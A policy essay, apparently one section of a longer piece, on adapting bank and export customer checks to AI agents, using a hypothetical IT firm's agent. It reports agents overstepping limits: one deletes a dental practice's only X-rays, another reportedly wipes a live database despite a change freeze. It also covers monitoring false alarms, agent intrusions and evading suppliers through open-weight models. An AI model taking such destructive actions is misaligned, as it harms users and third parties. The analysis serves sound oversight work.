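One way to let the agent delete volumes is to add a tool for it. The new tool would appear in the list of tools that Tidewell's software sends the model, so the reseller or developer could have a program look for it. The other way is to leave the tools alone and give the agent a more powerful access token. If the agent already has a general tool for running commands, the list sent to the model would not change.

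Bank rules would require the reseller to update Tidewell's file if monitoring turned up a change relevant to risk. That would work for the new tool but not for the new token. The closest export red flag is a request to service or upgrade a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before doing the work. An engineer sent to repair a machine may notice the alteration, but Tidewell can widen a token without asking its reseller for help.

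Even if the cloud rule applied to Tidewell, the firm would have to tell the reseller about a new investor with a 25 percent stake, but not about the agent's new power to wipe the disks of 400 businesses.

### The dentist's X-rays

One night the agent finds that the dental practice's disk is nearly full and deletes a folder of old X-rays. Nobody has another copy.

No one at Tidewell or the practice has done anything a bank would call suspicious. The agent was doing the job Tidewell had declared, for a client Tidewell had named, so an export inspector might well have given it a favourable rating. The cloud proposal covered activities that "seek to compromise or impair" computer systems, according to the text on AGORA, but the agent was only trying to free some space.

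Tidewell finds out when the dentist calls. None of the three systems would require Tidewell to tell the reseller or the developer, even though 399 other clients have the same agent and other deployers may have given the same model similar powers.

### Identity, ownership and purpose

Identification carries over to AI agents with little change. It is fairly cheap, gives investigators a starting point, and makes it harder for a banned customer to return. The cloud proposal would have required providers to explain how they would stop foreign customers who failed verification from opening new accounts, which is difficult if the provider has only an email address. But identification works best on the direct customer. The reseller would learn nothing about the recruitment agency from the passport of one of Tidewell's founders.

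Ownership is useful more narrowly, for finding customers controlled by a hostile government or a banned company and for linking accounts whose owners hide the connection. Bank practice is a poor guide to linking accounts. When banks add up cash transactions, FinCEN tells them to presume that businesses with the same owner operate separately, unless there are signs that they don't, such as shared staff and premises or one business repeatedly paying another's expenses. An AI developer should probably be less willing to presume that accounts are separate, because opening fifty accounts costs little and can hide heavy use.

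For most deployers, though, knowing the owners would not reduce the risk much. Similarly, FinCEN says that identifying a bank customer's owners with stakes below 25 percent may not reduce the particular risk the customer poses, and that the bank may do better to monitor the customer more closely or ask about expected activity.

A declared purpose is useful for overseeing an agent only if the supplier asks for specifics. "IT administration" could describe either making a backup or stealing a database. On a more useful form, the supplier would ask which systems the agent can reach, whether it can delete data or create administrator accounts, which actions need a person's approval, and who keeps the backups. Tidewell could answer these questions in an afternoon, and software could check some of the answers against Tidewell's traffic. The form would also have to include a duty to report changes,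 because the answers could be out of date within a week.

### Monitoring and false alarms

A model supplier's greatest advantage over an exporter is in monitoring, since every request passes through the supplier's servers or its reseller's. The supplier would still miss Tidewell's wider token, and would also struggle to find rare cases among a very large number of others.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. An automated test catches 90 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real developer. The test would flag:

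*1,000 × 90% = 900 malicious accounts*

*999,000 × 1% = 9,990 honest accounts*

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts would be malicious, or about one in twelve. Honest accounts are so much more common that even a small error rate produces most of the alarms. The test would also miss 100 malicious accounts.

Changing one assumption, the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, makes a large difference:

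| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Catching more of the malicious accounts would help much less. If the test caught 99 percent of them but still flagged 1 percent of honest customers, it would produce 990 true alarms and the same 9,990 false ones, so only 9 percent of alarms would be true. A developer that wants useful alarms should therefore work mainly on flagging fewer honest customers.

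The developer's response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. If each review takes an hour, the original test would create 10,890 hours of work, or perhaps six full-time jobs, which a large company can afford. Automatically suspending every flagged account would cut off 9,990 honest customers, and if Tidewell were one of them, 400 businesses would lose their agent as well.

A second test can reduce the number of alarms before anyone has to read a file. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would flag 810 of the 900 malicious accounts and only about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones. About 89 percent of the remaining alarms would then be true, but the second test would miss another 90 malicious accounts. It is hard to find two tests whose mistakes are unrelated. A firm that tests its clients' security, for example, might fail both for the same innocent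 reason. A check on identity and declared work could clear such a firm because it relies on evidence other than the traffic.

### Reports, resellers, inspections and suspensions

Banks keep suspicious activity reports secret so that a criminal doesn't learn of the investigation. That reason applies to the recruitment agency but not to the X-rays, where secrecy would be harmful because Tidewell's other clients need to know immediately that the agent may delete things they want to keep. AI oversight would need a confidential channel for suspected crimes and an open one for accidents.

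It would also need a way for victims to reach the right supplier. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes an intrusion in 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations. The companies learned the two events were connected only when their investigations met. Customer checks would not have prevented the attack, because the agent belonged to the developer.

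Passing duties down a chain of companies suits AI agents well because the company at the end knows the most. Tidewell is best placed to notice that a recruitment agency with nine computers has asked for a backup of a tenth at another company's address. But it has twelve staff, few of whom will know much about compliance. The cloud proposal would have let American resellers use their provider's procedures. If Tidewell could use its reseller's procedures in the same way, it would not have to write its own. The reseller could also supply the software.

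Someone would still have to decide who is responsible when the chain fails. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that when a model gives a foreign user controlled technical information, the best candidate for "exporter" is the company that developed and deployed the model. That is simple if one company did both, but here the developer trained the model, the reseller sold access, and Tidewell decided who could use the agent. A law could reasonably divide the duties according to what each company can see, making Tidewell responsible for its clients and permissions and the developer responsible for the model's behaviour.

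Inspection would be cheaper than in export control because the reseller would not have to send anyone to Oregon. It could ask for a test account with some worthless files on it, fill the disk, and see what the agent deletes. This test might have revealed the danger to the X-rays, which asking about Tidewell's owners could not have done. But each client may have a different set-up, so the reseller would have to test a sample and repeat the tests after important changes.

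Suppliers can also cut off access to a hosted model in seconds, which helps when a theft is in progress. But the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models showed how many innocent users can lose a service at once, and stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do damage. If Tidewell's agent were moving a client's files to a new server, a suspension might leave them split between the old server and the new one.

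A supplier should therefore have milder options. It could refuse requests that include the deletion tool while letting the agent keep resetting passwords, or suspend a single client if Tidewell has given each client an identifier. Licence conditions are the equivalent in export control. A full suspension makes more sense when the deployer is malicious or will not answer questions.

### A general tool has no single end use

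The export system works best when a product fits some buyers and not others. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A bakery that orders access to a language model is not suspicious, even though the same access could help it write menus, steal passwords or design a weapon.

A Just Security article makes this objection about models' answers. Export law deals with separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a model can produce new information for anyone who asks. The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute of models from four leading American developers on several categories of weapons technology. In response to plain questions, with no attempt to get around safeguards, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check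 whether the answers were correct. Even so, an honest declaration of purpose at sign-up does not limit what a customer can ask for later.

The best answer to the objection comes from banking. Money has even more varied uses than a language model, and banks ask customers what sort of activity to expect and look for departures from it, rather than trying to approve each purchase. An AI supplier could do the same.

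An agent is also narrower than the model inside it. Tidewell's agent has a particular job, a list of tools and access to certain computers. It would be normal for a bakery to use a chatbot, but an agent that lets the bakery create administrator accounts on 400 networks should raise questions. Suspicious uses are harder to spot with general assistants that can use a browser and write their own programs, because almost any activity could be normal for them.

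### Honest customers also cause harm

Bank and export checks look for bad customers. Many agents do harm while working for good ones. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of attacks, accidents and security flaws involving AI agents. They recorded separately whether an adversary was involved and whether anyone suffered real harm:

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
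|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a laboratory | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw disclosed by whoever found it | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Of the 184 records with real harm, 87 (nearly half) had no adversary. In one of these, in July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

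Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. It contains only what people disclosed, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. It also includes some physical machines and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's advice. The near-even split is therefore weak evidence of the true proportions, though it is good evidence that accidents are too common to treat as a minor concern.

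Accidents have continued. Landymore (2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition (*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Agents can also harm strangers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, cites an agent that reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. An identity check on that agent's user would presumably have found nothing suspicious.

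Safety tests can also miss failures that no attacker causes. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that an attacker triggers the failure in every one. An agent that passed them all could still delete the X-rays with no attacker involved.

A defender of customer checks can reply that they work better when customers are honest. The main weakness of bank checks is that they rely on what customers say, and launderers lie. Tidewell does not want to lose a dentist's files and has little reason to lie about its tokens. A supplier that already has to question its customers could add a few questions about deletion, approval and backups with little extra work, and some customers would discover a problem while looking for the answers.

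That is a strong reply, but honest customers can also be wrong. PocketOS did not realise how much its access token allowed, so it might have given a false answer in good faith. Questions about permissions should come with a program that tests the permissions, and with limits that apply even when the deployer misunderstands its own system.

### Prompts are more private than payments

A bank can see that somebody paid a clinic, but a company that reads prompts might see what the patient said there. BlueDot Impact points out that some people use AI as a therapist or treat it like a close friend.

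Tidewell's case is worse in one respect, because the people concerned may not know that they are using AI. When the agent looks through the dental practice's files, parts of patients' records may go to the model, along with passwords and staff emails. The patients did not agree to let a cloud company's investigators read their records.

Governments may object too. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected the proposed cloud rule to revive European worries about American surveillance, and cited French AI experts who had warned about privacy and trade secrets. Routine access to prompts would be far more intrusive than anything in that rule.

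BlueDot Impact's partial answer is that a model doesn't need very harmful capabilities to act as a therapist. A developer could allow such uses with few questions and save identity checks for models or features that could do serious damage. For agents, it could also focus on tools and permissions, since knowing that an agent can delete storage volumes reveals nothing about anyone's health.

This separation is only partial, because even the name of a deleted file can reveal a diagnosis. A program could look for dangerous actions and show a person only the relevant part, but an investigator who wants to know whether a backup was really a theft will eventually have to look at what the agent copied. The law would need to limit who can see this data, what they can use it for and how long they can keep it. Otherwise a system for catching a few criminals could end up storing a lot of private information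 about other people.

### Nobody has to receive the reports

AI developers have no equivalent of FinCEN to which they must report suspicious deployers. The reseller could call the police if it suspected the recruitment agency, but an officer in Oregon might not know what to do with a log of tool requests. If another developer had reported the same agency a month earlier, nobody would necessarily connect the two reports.

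A new public body might not be able to use the information it received. Allison and Triolo doubted that the information that cloud companies collected would be enough for officials to identify risks or decide how to respond. If the developer in the earlier calculation forwarded every flag, officials would also receive eleven false alarms for every useful report.

The Bank Secrecy Act was in force for 20 years before FinCEN existed, so the lack of a dedicated body is a poor reason to give up on reporting. A government could start by naming an existing agency to receive a small number of serious reports, then create a more specialised one if the reports proved useful. It would also have to enforce the duty to report, which American regulators at first failed to do with banks.

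Tidewell may have clients in several countries, so one national body might not be enough. Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would only confirm that a foreign customer had notified its government, and would not routinely pass the customer's details to the US government. For agents, Tidewell's reseller could similarly confirm that a foreign deployer had reported a serious accident to its own government. This would reduce the fear of American surveillance, but it would depend on governments trusting one another enough to share accident reports.

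### Open-weight models offer a way around the supplier

If Tidewell dislikes its reseller's questions, it can download an open-weight model and run the agent on that, outside the developer's control. It could also avoid the checks by using an unofficial reseller, but open-weight models are harder to deal with because using one may not break any contract. Just Security warns that strict rules could hurt American companies without improving security if Chinese developers offered similar models with fewer restrictions.

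The argument is strongest for determined criminals, yet some of them still use hosted models. *Who Owns This Agent?* cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. It also cites a lone attacker who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. An attacker who switches to an open model loses convenience and often capability. These cases do not show that most attackers would stay if the checks became stricter, and some already use open models.

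Tidewell might also still depend on another supplier after leaving the developer. A large open-weight model needs expensive chips, which Tidewell would probably have to rent. Other companies host open-weight models and sell API access to them, so they have their own accounts and traffic. Companies that rent out chips or host models could take over the checks, and the 2024 cloud rule would fit chip rental better than it fits a developer's API. These checks would not cover a small model running on a computer in Tidewell's office.

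For honest deployers, the main danger is that burdensome checks will drive them away from hosted models. Tidewell uses a hosted model because it is good and somebody else maintains it. It would probably accept a short form, an occasional test of its agent and a duty to report new powers. If the reseller demanded a passport from every employee of all 400 clients, Tidewell might switch to an open-weight model, and then nobody outside the firm would check what its agent could delete.
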